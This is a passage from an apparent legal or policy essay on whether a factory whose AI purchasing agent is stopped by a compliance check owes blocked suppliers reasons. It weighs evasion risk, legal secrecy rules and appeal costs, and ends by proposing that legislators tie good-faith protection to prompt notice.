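A duty to give reasons could apply only when an agent had chosen a supplier and a compliance check then refused it. The compliance layer's log already records these cases. Extending the duty to every purchase that didn't happen would be absurd, because an agent may compare 200 valves, and the 199 losing sellers have no claim to an explanation. The narrower duty would miss suppliers that the system removes before the agent chooses, so the factory would need to record those exclusions too.

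Even this narrower duty faces several objections.

**Giving reasons can help evaders.** The risk is serious for fraud checks, since a criminal who knows a fixed limit can stay just inside it. It is much smaller for sanctions matches. A sanctioned firm that learns why its order failed can change its name and try again, but the lists are public and it can already look itself up. The factory could disclose the list entry but keep its threshold and ownership data secret. For a fraud rule, it could give the supplier only a general reason and show the full rule to an independent reviewer. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in the phone contract case, where an authority or a court sees the disputed information and decides how much of it the person should get.

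An evader could also send invented names to the appeals address, one after another, to find out which ones pass. The factory can limit this by answering only appeals about orders that its agent tried to place.

**The law may require secrecy.** Banks generally may not tell customers that they have reported them for suspected money laundering. Under the P2B Regulation, a platform doesn't have to give specific reasons when the law forbids it. But these secrecy rules apply mainly to banks and certain other regulated businesses, and a resemblance to a name on a public list is not in itself a report of suspicion. A factory that buys valves can rarely withhold its reasons on this ground.

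**Appeals cost money.** In the earlier example of 10,000 purchase orders, the check flagged 288, of which 198 were permitted. If the factory blocked and notified all 288 suppliers and half of them replied, it would have 144 cases to review, which would take 36 hours at 15 minutes each. That seems affordable for a firm of that size. The estimate could be too low if suppliers also complain about sales they lost for reasons unrelated to compliance. Almost half of the disputes that reached Appeals Centre Europe were ineligible, and someone still had to screen them out.

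The factory could save some of that time by automatically asking the supplier for a registration number as soon as the check flags a name. The answer would then often arrive before a reviewer opens the case.

The factory's lawyers may prefer not to explain a block, because a letter that admits to a mistaken match is evidence against the factory, while a supplier that hears nothing can't sue. Legislators could reverse this incentive by making the existing protection for good-faith refusals depend on notice. A firm that promptly told the supplier about the block and considered its evidence would keep the protection even if the match turned out to be wrong.
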